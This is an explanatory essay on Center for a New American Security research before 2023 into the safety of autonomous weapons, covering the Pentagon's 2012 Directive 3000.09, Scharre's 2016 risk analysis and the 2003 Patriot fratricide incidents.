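# CNAS research on military AI safety and stability before 2023, and what became of its ideas

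## The think tank and the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that works on US defence and national security policy. In the decade before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, its authors wrote about the hazards of handing military tasks to machines: weapons that hit the wrong targets, software accidents that unfold faster than anyone can react, arms races, and crises that escalate by mistake. Several of these authors had worked at the Pentagon or went there later. One of them, Paul Scharre, led the drafting of the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, before joining CNAS. Much of the vocabulary in the research that followed came from this directive.

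Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. The centre takes no institutional positions and says its publications reflect "the views of their authors alone". The phrase "CNAS argued" is therefore imprecise, because individuals wrote under their own names and their colleagues were free to disagree.

A think tank like CNAS also works through its staff. A brochure, *About the Center for a New American Security* (2012), describes a team of 35 that mixed scholars with former policymakers and serving officers. It says the centre measures its success by how effectively "our ideas and our people influence U.S. policy". Flournoy's career shows why people are part of that measure. She became under secretary of defense for policy in 2009 and left in February 2012. A year later, CNAS (2013) announced that both founders were coming back to chair its board.

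Scharre also worked at both the Pentagon and CNAS. *Robotics revolutionary*, a profile from the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes Scharre's career from the Army Rangers to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where Scharre worked from 2008 to 2013, and then to CNAS. The profile and the introduction to Scharre (2023), a CNAS commentary on the directive's later revision, both credit Scharre with leading the working group that drafted the directive. Scharre did this as a Pentagon official before joining CNAS, so the 2012 directive cannot count as a product of Scharre's CNAS research, and the ideas in this case passed from the Pentagon to the think tank.

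### The directive of November 2012

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), numbered Directive 3000.09, took effect on November 21, 2012. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary, signed it. The directive was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Two days before the directive took effect, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic had published *Losing Humanity*, a report arguing against "killer robots". The gap was too short for the report to have prompted the directive's drafting, but together the two documents began the public debate. By early 2015 a coalition of 54 organisations was campaigning for a ban, and governments had held a first round of talks under a United Nations weapons convention.

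The directive doesn't explain why the department wanted it, but according to its purpose clause, the guidelines are meant to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning uses of force that harm people or objects the operators did not intend to target. The glossary's list of causes of failure includes coding errors, operator mistakes and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. It also includes jamming, decoys and cyber attacks by adversaries trying to make the weapon fail, a threat most safety-critical machines don't face.

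The directive requires both testing, which lowers the probability of a failure, and a means of stopping the weapon, which limits the damage once a failure has begun. The tests must be realistic and involve adaptive adversaries, and the system must be tested again after any later change to check that the change has not weakened a safety feature. The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement in the time its commander intended must break off or seek further human input.

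In the policy section of the text, "loss of control" means control passing to unauthorised parties, for instance through hacking. Later CNAS work used the phrase more broadly, for any system that no longer behaves as its operators intend.

### In, on and out of the loop

The directive sorts weapons by what the human does. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. A human-supervised weapon is a type of autonomous weapon that an operator can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that a human has chosen.

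A self-parking car can illustrate all three categories, and its sensors and software could be identical in each case. If the car backs into the space in stages and waits after each one for the driver to press a button, the driver is *in* the loop. If it completes the whole manoeuvre while the driver watches with a foot over the brake, the driver is *on* the loop. If the driver has got out and has no way to stop the car, the driver is *out* of the loop.

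Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, based their account on that separation. Michael Horowitz was then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and an adjunct fellow at CNAS, and he later oversaw the directive's 2023 revision. He and Scharre argued that people use the word "autonomy" for at least three independent things: the relation between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the task it performs.

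A machine's complexity is separate from how much humans control it, as thermostats show. A mechanical thermostat responds to temperature in one simple way, a programmable one follows rules, and a learning one adjusts itself in ways nobody could work out by reading its code, but all three run unsupervised when the house is empty. Scharre and Horowitz compared a toaster with a landmine to show that the task matters too. Both use simple mechanical switches and run without human involvement once activated, but their risks are very different. They considered it meaningless to call a machine "autonomous" without naming its task.

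The scheme's first category, weapons with a human in the loop, includes even some that steer themselves after launch. The German *Zaunkönig* torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew could not call it back, but it belongs in this category because they had chosen a ship before firing. Modern "fire and forget" missiles belong there for the same reason.

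Human-supervised weapons, such as the American Aegis and Patriot systems, are mostly defences against missiles, rockets and shells that arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such weapons or were developing them. Weapons with the human out of the loop were rare. The clearest example was the Israeli Harpy, which flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any enemy radar that fits its criteria.

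A footnote in the paper compares two weapons that destroy radars, the Harpy and the American HARM missile, to show when a human no longer chooses the target. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay up for at least 2.7 hours. The HARM covers at most 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour. It is airborne for about four and a half minutes, so it is useful only against a radar already known to be there. The Harpy's operator knows only the kind of target and the area. A loitering weapon's sensor need not be more advanced than a homing missile's, because the weapon's flight time and range remove the human from the choice of target.

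Scharre and Horowitz tightened the directive's wording to define an autonomous weapon as one whose purpose is to find and attack particular targets that no human has decided to attack. They were answering critics who held that any missile with a seeker already "selects" its target. They replied that if this were so, autonomous weapons would be some seventy years old and the debate about them would be pointless.

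The reply is fair, but the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is still less clear than it looks. Under the directive, a missile that finds its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that nothing else is in its field of view. The classification then depends on procedure and probability, and an outsider could assess neither by inspecting the missile. Scharre and Horowitz accepted that procedure matters and urged readers to study a weapon's intended use as well as its seeker.

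Supervision is the other weak point. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2013 that machines may act too quickly for a human override to be effective, which would leave the supervisor out of the loop in practice. Scharre and Horowitz reprinted the passage in an appendix and partly agreed, conceding that the operator of a missile defence system may be unable to prevent a first wrong shot. But the operator can prevent further ones, if necessary by physically disabling the machine, which is on the same ship or base. This kind of supervision does more to limit the consequences of a failure than to make one less likely.

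The paper also argued that it was premature to demand a ban before anyone had agreed on what to ban, and it objected to proposals that would cover weapons long in use. It started from the premise that autonomous weapons, however defined, "generally do not exist today", and then favoured a definition that fitted this premise. But the supervised defensive weapons of those 30 countries meet the definition, so the paper had to list them as a notable exception.

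### Human judgment and the senior review

The central rule of the 2012 directive is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define this phrase, and the wording does not require a separate judgment for each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing a target, or by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that will choose its own. Advocates of new international rules came to prefer a rival standard, "meaningful human control", whose meaning is also disputed.

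The standard covers every weapon within the directive's scope, but only some also need an extra layer of approval, the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary procurement process, provided that, if the radio link fails, those carried on unmanned craft can engage only targets an authorised operator had already selected. Human-supervised weapons also take the ordinary route if they defend a crewed vehicle or base against sudden or massed attack and do not select people as targets. So do autonomous systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some forms of electronic jamming. All other weapons covered by the directive need the senior review.

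| Weapon | Human role | Route under the 2012 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at an aircraft the pilot has chosen | In the loop | Ordinary approval |
| Shipboard gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew watches | On the loop | Ordinary approval |
| A similar supervised gun that selects people as targets | On the loop | Senior review |
| Munition that searches a wide area and strikes any enemy radar it finds | Out of the loop | Senior review |
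| Mines and cyber weapons | Varies | Outside the directive |

The review takes place twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Each time three people must approve: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary then responsible for acquisition and technology, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. At the first stage they examine a design and plans, and must confirm five points, including that the design leaves room for appropriate human judgment, that it addresses failures, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. The second stage has six points and requires evidence, including test results under realistic conditions, adequate training and a finished legal review. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive everything except the legal review.

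### The common misreading

The directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, though many people, including some senior officers, have believed that it did. Mark Gubrud, a campaigner for a ban, recognized this within a week. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Gubrud (2012) read the text as a sign that the United States would develop such weapons under certain guidelines. Gubrud cited a line under which commanders "shall" use autonomous systems in accordance with the directive, but that line only orders them to stay within the rules and does not oblige anyone to use the weapons.

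The belief that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise attacks lasted for years. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, gathered examples in 2022 in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In February 2021 an army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Two months later a four-star general described a similar limit for lethal force against people as "well within our current policies". Allen answered that no such requirement existed and that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Some of what the colonel thought was forbidden did not even need to go through the senior review.

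Statements by senior officials may have added to the confusion. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, quoted Carter, who had signed the directive and was by then defence secretary, as promising that there would always be a human being involved in decisions about the use of force. The promise is compatible with the directive if the "decision" can be the one to launch, but a listener could easily take it to mean that a human must decide on every shot.

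The mistake was even easier to make because, as of 2022, no part of the department had even tried to take a weapon through the senior review, according to CSIS. Allen thought this was perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the review was. But it is weaker evidence than that, because there would also have been no submissions if nobody had wanted such a weapon, or if officers had held back because they thought the policy forbade it, as the colonel did. Nobody could know how well the review worked until somebody used it.

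CNAS itself misstated the policy early on. In *20YY*, Work and Brimley (2014) wrote that Pentagon guidelines "direct that a human be in the loop for offensive lethal force decisions". They thank Scharre, who had led the drafting of the policy, in the report's acknowledgements. One of the report's endnotes is closer to the policy's text, describing a restriction on autonomous lethal force outside narrow, supervised defensive roles.

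### The robotics reports of 2014

Robert Work, then the chief executive of CNAS, and Shawn Brimley, its director of studies, wrote *20YY*. The report opened what CNAS (2014) announced on January 22 of that year as a multiyear initiative on technology and the future of warfare. Danger was not the report's main subject. The title leaves the date open because Work and Brimley were sure that a robotic age of war was coming but did not want to argue about the decade.

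Their case begins with the United States losing the near monopoly on guided weapons it had held for two decades. Ships and aircraft able to survive an enemy's guided salvos cost more with each generation, and so did their crews, which meant a smaller force. Missile defence also cost more than attack, since stopping a single ballistic missile could take two interceptors at $10 million to $15 million each. Meanwhile, civilian companies were making computing and robotics cheaper for everyone, including rivals.

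Work and Brimley concluded that having large numbers of forces would matter again and that cheap unmanned machines could supply them. In a swarm, a large group of robots that coordinate among themselves, each machine is expendable, and the group weakens gradually as machines are lost. They pictured humans behind the front, directing the mission and authorising lethal attacks, but also expected that a human would have to stay in the loop in fewer cases over time.

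The same report contains an early warning about crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first or escalating in haste. In September 2013 a Chinese military drone flew towards the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and Japan scrambled fighter jets. Work and Brimley observed that decades of encounters between crewed ships and aircraft had produced norms that helped to keep tense moments from getting out of hand, and that unmanned systems had no such norms. They thought the chances of miscalculation in places like the South China Sea were "quite high", but they gave the matter one paragraph and offered no remedy beyond saying that new norms were needed.

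Scharre, who directed the new initiative, followed with two similar reports. In *Robotics on the Battlefield* (May 2014), Scharre explained that a single uninhabited machine can fly further and stay longer than a crewed one, and take risks no commander would take with a pilot. Scharre argued that whoever worked out how best to use the technology would win the robotics revolution, even if others had invented it or owned better versions. Air & Space Forces Magazine read the report as a call for the military to push harder on combat robots, against resistance in parts of the services. In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (October 2014), Scharre turned to swarms and urged the United States to exploit them first, because much of the underlying technology would be widely available. The Nation (2024) called Scharre an early enthusiast of the idea.

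The influence of these reports on the Pentagon is harder to establish. In the foreword to a later report, CNAS called *20YY* the intellectual foundation of the "third offset strategy", a drive for new military technology that Work went on to lead in government. Work's authorship of *20YY* and leadership of the strategy make the link credible, but the claim that the report was its "foundation" comes from CNAS itself.

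At CNAS, largely the same people promoted military robots and studied their dangers. The 2015 paper by Scharre and Horowitz was the first product of a project on "ethical autonomy". The MacArthur Foundation funded the project, and one of its two hosts was the initiative that had just published the case for swarms. The two positions can be compatible, since someone who believes that robotic war is coming anyway has good reason to want the United States to be both ahead and careful. But they can also conflict, because a military rushing to field swarms before its rivals has less time for the testing that Directive 3000.09 requires.

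## How autonomous weapons fail: the 2016 risk analysis

Directive 3000.09 required the Pentagon to minimise both the probability and the consequences of weapon failures, but gave no method for estimating either. Scharre (2016) tried to supply one in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. CNAS published the report on February 29, 2016, in the "ethical autonomy" series that Scharre and Horowitz had started a year earlier.

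Scharre set aside law and morality and compared the risk of an autonomous weapon with that of a similar weapon that waits for a human to approve each target. He assumed that the autonomous weapon would work lawfully and well most of the time, so the danger lay in the rare occasions when it didn't. He thought this level of performance was already possible in 2016 for narrow uses, such as attacks on military vehicles or undersea targets with no civilians nearby.

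### Damage potential

In this analysis, a failure is a loss of control in the broad CNAS sense, meaning that a system no longer behaves as its operators intend, whether or not it resists them. A toaster that burns the bread and a missile that homes in on the wrong ship have both failed. Operators control a machine they are not steering by predicting its behavior, so that they use it only where it works, and by correcting it when it goes wrong. Risk combines the probability of losing control with the harm done before someone regains it.

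Scharre called that harm the weapon's damage potential. It depends on the inherent hazard, meaning what the weapon carries, what it attacks and where. It also depends on the time between failure and correction, the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition and the weapon's geographic reach. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

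The report has no formula, but the number of wrong shots is roughly the rate of fire multiplied by the time it takes to stop the weapon, up to the limit of its ammunition. A launcher that fires every ten seconds and takes a minute to stop will fire about six times, or four times if it holds only four missiles. If the crew can stop it in twenty seconds, it will fire about twice. The warhead and the surroundings determine how much harm each shot does, and the weapon's reach determines how many wrong targets it can find.

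The delay also explains why a human supervisor may have less control than the word "supervisor" suggests. The driver of a self-driving car has time to brake when the car is moving slowly along a quiet street, but an inattentive driver with a steering wheel has only what Scharre called "the illusion of control" at motorway speed in dense traffic.

### Four weapons with one faulty algorithm

To separate the effect of autonomy from the quality of the software, Scharre imagined four weapons that hunt enemy radars with the same sensor and targeting algorithm. Two are the HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition, which he and Horowitz had already compared. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and can return to base. One drone sends data on each target, perhaps with an image, to a human controller and waits for approval, while the other attacks whatever fits its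 criteria. Scharre then supposed that the shared algorithm mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Wrong targets it can hit | How people can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A human, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One | Fire no more missiles |
| Harpy munition | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | One | Launch no more, though those in flight may be beyond recall |
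| Drone that asks permission | A human, during the flight | Hours | One for each mistaken approval | Refuse the next request |
| Drone that does not ask | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles | Wait until it runs out or comes home |

The HARM can hit a friendly object by mistake only if the object is in the seeker's narrow field of view during a few minutes of flight. The Harpy searches a wide area for hours, so it is more likely to come across something it will misidentify. The drone that needs permission to fire searches just as widely, but each missile goes to one place that a human has approved, and the controller can stop after one bad shot. The drone that can fire without permission can repeat its mistake until it runs out of ammunition, perhaps thousands of miles from anyone who might notice.

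The comparison shows that the same software error can cause a minor accident in one weapon and a disaster in another, but it doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of autonomy. A single Harpy, like a single HARM, can destroy only one wrong target. Its long search raises the probability of hitting a wrong target more than the damage from each failure, although Scharre counts the difference as damage potential. The damage grows when a commander has twenty Harpies in the air and learns of the fault after the first one strikes. The difference between the two drones comes as much from the number of missiles on board as from the absence of a human.

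Identical weapons run identical software, so they share the same flaws, and an enemy who learns to fool one can fool the rest. Scharre therefore told militaries to add up the damage that all weapons of one type in operation at the same time could do. By contrast, one soldier's error can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same moment. Scharre called the worst outcome "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side.

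### Why testing does not find every fault

Scharre gave several reasons to doubt that anyone can reliably find a weapon's flaws before a war. The first was the amount of code. Commercial software averages 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, and rigorous testing has in some cases reduced that to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would have between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though most would be harmless. NASA removed the known errors from the space shuttle's software, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers went through them at great expense.

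Other failures come from a system's environment. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, a predictable event that nobody had tested the software for. The jets lost navigation and followed their tanker aircraft home, according to *Army of None* (2018), the book in which Scharre expanded the analysis.

A more capable machine copes with more situations and may fail less often, but it is harder to understand, so its operators have more trouble knowing when it will fail. Scharre argued that complex systems may behave predictably and safely almost all the time, with the uncertainty confined to edge cases.

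Neural networks, which learn from data instead of following programmers' rules, make those edges harder to find. Scharre's example was an experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, who made images that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The network they tested normally recognised objects about as well as humans do, but it identified these images as animals and other things with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. No human would make these mistakes, so an operator can't anticipate them by imagining what might confuse a person. *Army of None* added that most of the image-recognition networks then in use seemed to share the weakness, and that an attacker could exploit it without knowing a network's internal structure. If so, buying weapons from several manufacturers would give less protection against a fleet-wide failure than one might hope.

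The 2016 report discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to handle the full range of human intellectual tasks, in only one footnote. The footnote accompanies a passage on the "brittleness" of machines, their inability to step outside their instructions when circumstances change. Scharre conceded that a general intelligence might in theory adapt as people do, but thought it would bring "other potentially more serious challenges", and referred readers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

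### Normal accidents

Scharre relied on the sociologist Charles Perrow for the claim that some failures will always get through. Perrow argued that "normal accidents" are rare but inevitable over time in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex when its parts affect each other in more ways than anyone can list, and tightly coupled when a fault passes from one part to the next so quickly that people have no time to think or improvise. A large office is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake can sit on someone's desk until a colleague notices it.

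The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor shut itself down as designed but stayed hot. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, and its indicator light failed.

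All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve, and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion. Each fault was ordinary, and engineers could have prevented any one of them. Scharre concluded that nobody had foreseen the combination of faults, and that the operators could not correct a machine whose condition they could not see. Such confusion lengthens the time between failure and correction, which increases damage potential.

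### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The report's best military evidence comes from the Patriot, an American air defence system used in the invasion of Iraq. Its main task there was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In less than two weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23 (Scharre dates the incident to March 24). The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.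 The Patriot's radar sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer. Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit instruments did not show.

A second kind of IFF code, which all coalition aircraft used, might have saved the aircraft's crew, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and had little information about other aircraft in the area. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The inquiry listed eight contributory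 factors, including aircraft routes planned without regard to the positions of the Patriot batteries.

Scharre attributed the accident to three simultaneous failures: the computer's misidentification, the IFF failure and the human's approval of the shot. The approval was a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that the IFF system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

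A Patriot shot down the second aircraft, a US Navy F-18 fighter, on April 2. The fullest account is in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), which CNAS published in the same series. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for decades and led the army's study of the human side of the shootdowns. After the Tornado was lost, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any shot, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode.

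On April 2, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the system was in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire, which the officer had either forgotten or never known. A launcher fired at the track. In Hawley's reconstruction, the interceptor switched on its seeker near the end of its flight, found no missile, and locked on to the F-18, which was nearby. Scharre, whose report cites correspondence with Hawley, said the F-18 may simply have been in the wrong place, but that the reason the missile hit it was still unknown.

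The two accidents had different causes, which fits the theory that a complex system can fail in many ways. But the safeguard commanders adopted after the Tornado was lost created the conditions for the mistaken order ten days later.

### Rare failures and large numbers

The Patriot's error rate depends on which incidents are counted. Scharre and Hawley counted 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft, for an error rate of 18 per cent. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives three in 12 because it includes an American F-16 whose pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. Nobody was hurt in that incident. Because the Patriot never fired, two in 11 is the better measure of how often it fired at the wrong target.

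But the Patriot also had so many chances to fail that even a tiny failure rate would produce accidents. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition flights, and put the possible encounters between the two "in the millions". If every battery had encountered every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters.

Scharre turned this into a warning for officials who approve weapons. They would reject one that had a 1 in 10 chance of attacking friendly forces, but if tests showed a chance of 1 in 10,000, they might think it safe. Over 2 million encounters, however, that rate gives:

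2,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 200 failures

Scharre himself wrote less precisely of "millions" of encounters and failures "in the hundreds". Assuming the same 2 million encounters, the Patriot's two shootdowns amount to a failure rate of one in a million. That is a hundredth of the hypothetical weapon's rate, yet army investigators still called the Patriot's record unacceptable.

The figure of 200 is an average that assumes nobody stops or repairs the weapon along the way. In Iraq, after the F-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more during the invasion. The number of encounters with friendly aircraft also depends partly on how many batteries the army chooses to send. According to MIT Technology Review, the Defense Science Board suggested that the army had sent too many because of flawed intelligence about Iraq's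 strength.

Officials also need to know the failure rate. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need roughly 30,000 trials in a row without a failure, under conditions that resemble a future war. Without such data, officials fall back on judgment. Scharre recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's finding, after the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle *Columbia* broke up fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests that the engineers were closer.

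### What an enemy adds

Unlike a nuclear plant, which everyone working there wants to run safely, a weapon has an enemy who may break into its software, feed it false data (spoofing), or learn how it behaves and exploit that. Scharre called the last method behavioural hacking. It creates a trade-off for designers, because the more predictable a weapon is to its owners, the easier it may be for an opponent to trick. Opposing machines can also interact in ways that neither side has tested, because rivals don't share their algorithms.

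Scharre's model for this was the stock market. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes, in what became known as the "flash crash". According to US regulators, a program completed a large sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it and to each other. Others have disputed that account, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market by similar means. Scharre claimed that automated trading had at least made the crash worse. That is enough for the comparison, which requires that machines act faster than their supervisors and that their owners compete.

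Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price falls too fast. These give people time to think but don't prevent sudden falls, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. War has no regulator that can halt it. Scharre concluded that militaries would have to build in their own safeguards, or risk a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can intervene. No such war has occurred, so the argument rests on the analogy with markets. A flash war might do more lasting harm than a market crash, even if it were less likely, because stock prices can recover within the hour, unlike destroyed aircraft and their crews.

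### The navy's submarines

The strongest evidence that accidents are not inevitable comes from organisations that run dangerous machines for decades with hardly any accidents. Researchers who study these "high-reliability organisations" credit trained people, constant attention to what might go wrong and a habit of learning from near misses.

The US Navy's submarine force is the best case. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the navy began SUBSAFE, a programme in which inspectors check every safety-critical part during design, construction and repair. By 2003, when an admiral gave Congress these figures, the navy had lost one more submarine, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

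Scharre accepted the record but doubted that others could copy it. The submarine force is a small and unusual community, and Russian and Soviet submarines have had far more accidents. He wrote that bringing every military unit in every country with autonomous weapons up to that standard would be "effectively impossible". This is a good argument against expecting SUBSAFE to make such weapons safe everywhere, but a weaker one against a single navy using them in one well-run community.

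In *Army of None* Scharre took the challenge more seriously. He writes that, according to normal accident theory, a record like SUBSAFE's should not be possible. He also describes a visit to the training centre for Aegis, the navy's shipboard air defence system. Aegis crews write and test their own rules for automatic fire before a deployment. When they arrive in a new area, they run those rules with the weapons physically disconnected to see what the system would have shot at. The captain who commanded the centre had 18 years' experience before taking charge of an Aegis ship, whereas the Patriot officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh from training.

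The book then gives three reasons why this success may not carry over to fully autonomous weapons in war. Reliable organisations learn from daily practice, but war is rare and differs from exercises. Such organisations also don't usually face anyone who is trying to make them fail. Finally, their reliability comes from people who notice trouble and adapt, and those people are absent once a fully autonomous weapon is on its way. The machine would have to be highly reliable by itself, and *Army of None* found no precedent for that in a machine of sufficient complexity. Aegis's own record supports the point about experience. Its good record since the late 1980s comes largely from peacetime, and its worst accident happened during a gun battle.

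### Can the theory be wrong?

Normal accident theory is hard to refute. It predicts a failure "over a long enough time horizon", with no deadline, so an accident confirms it but a safe decade does not count against it. Near misses are also ambiguous. *Army of None* relies on a study of American nuclear weapons by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who took a long series of close calls as support for Perrow. An optimist could take the same incidents as proof that the safeguards worked, since none ended in a nuclear explosion. The modest version of the theory, that no complex machine is perfectly safe, is true of nearly everything and is little help to a defence ministry deciding which weapons to buy.

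A stronger version of the claim is that the worst accidents come from combinations nobody could have foreseen. *Machine Failing* tests this against the Patriot shootdowns, quoting Scharre's description of them as normal accidents. The F-18 case fits fairly well, because radars working close together produced false tracks that would have been hard to discover in advance. The Tornado case does not fit, because operators and pilots already knew about most of the trouble with IFF. The article traces the failures to the way the Pentagon buys software, in which contractors settle on a design early and soldiers try it only when it has become too expensive to change.

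An earlier Patriot failure supports this view. In February 1991 a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

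Hawley's testimony also suggests that the danger could have been foreseen. In 1992 Hawley warned in a paper about heavy reliance on automation in air defence, and a technical specialist on the army's investigation later said that the paper "predicted everything that happened" to the Patriot in Iraq. Yet Hawley too calls the shootdowns normal accidents. These positions are consistent if Hawley foresaw the type of accident (crews who trust a machine they do not understand) but not the particular chain of events. *Army of None* is less consistent. It describes the shootdowns in one chapter as inevitable from the perspective of Perrow's theory, but says in the next that greater vigilance could have prevented at least the loss of the Tornado.

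The disagreement affects how armies should reduce the risk from autonomous weapons. If most accidents come from known faults that nobody repairs, better procurement and training will remove most of that risk. If a substantial share come from surprises, armies also have to limit the damage any one failure can do. The Patriot record includes both kinds of accident, so it supports Scharre's advice to limit potential damage better than it supports calling accidents "inevitable".

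### Humans also make mistakes

A critic can also object that the comparison is too generous to human operators, because the report's main evidence about the danger of autonomous weapons includes the Tornado shootdown, which a person approved. Scharre replied that the crews' errors caused individual losses, but human involvement kept those losses from multiplying. A Patriot that nobody could switch off might have kept misreading aircraft as missiles.

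People also cause disasters that a machine might have avoided. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending to attack. *Army of None* attributes this to human error and suggests that more automation might have helped. *Machine Failing* puts more emphasis on the display, which did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An engineer had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. Without it, sailors had to compare altitudes themselves during a battle.

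CNA (2018), a US defence research organisation, concluded from recent American operations that international talks should focus more on reducing inadvertent engagements and less on human control for its own sake. This reasoning supports using autonomous weapons if they hit the wrong target less often.

Scharre allowed that autonomous weapons might fail less often than humans, so the dispute is about how to compare frequent small losses with rare large ones. Suppose human crews choose the wrong target once in every hundred engagements, or about ten times in a campaign of a thousand engagements. Now suppose a fleet of a thousand autonomous weapons has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a flaw that makes every weapon fire on its own side. The fleet would average one wrong shot per campaign, a tenth of the human figure, but that average combines 999 campaigns with no wrong shots and one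 with a thousand. A ministry that wants to minimize average deaths will choose the machines, while one that fears losing a whole force at once may not. The 2016 report makes a strong case for including the rare disaster in the calculation, but has no evidence of how likely it is.

Scharre did not call for a ban in the report. He saw a clear use for supervised autonomous defences against massed missile attacks, where people are too slow to respond. The case for fully autonomous attack seemed weaker to him, because short-range radio links that resist jamming could often let someone in a nearby aircraft approve each target. Since such weapons would eventually fail, the military need for them would have to be "quite high" to justify their use.

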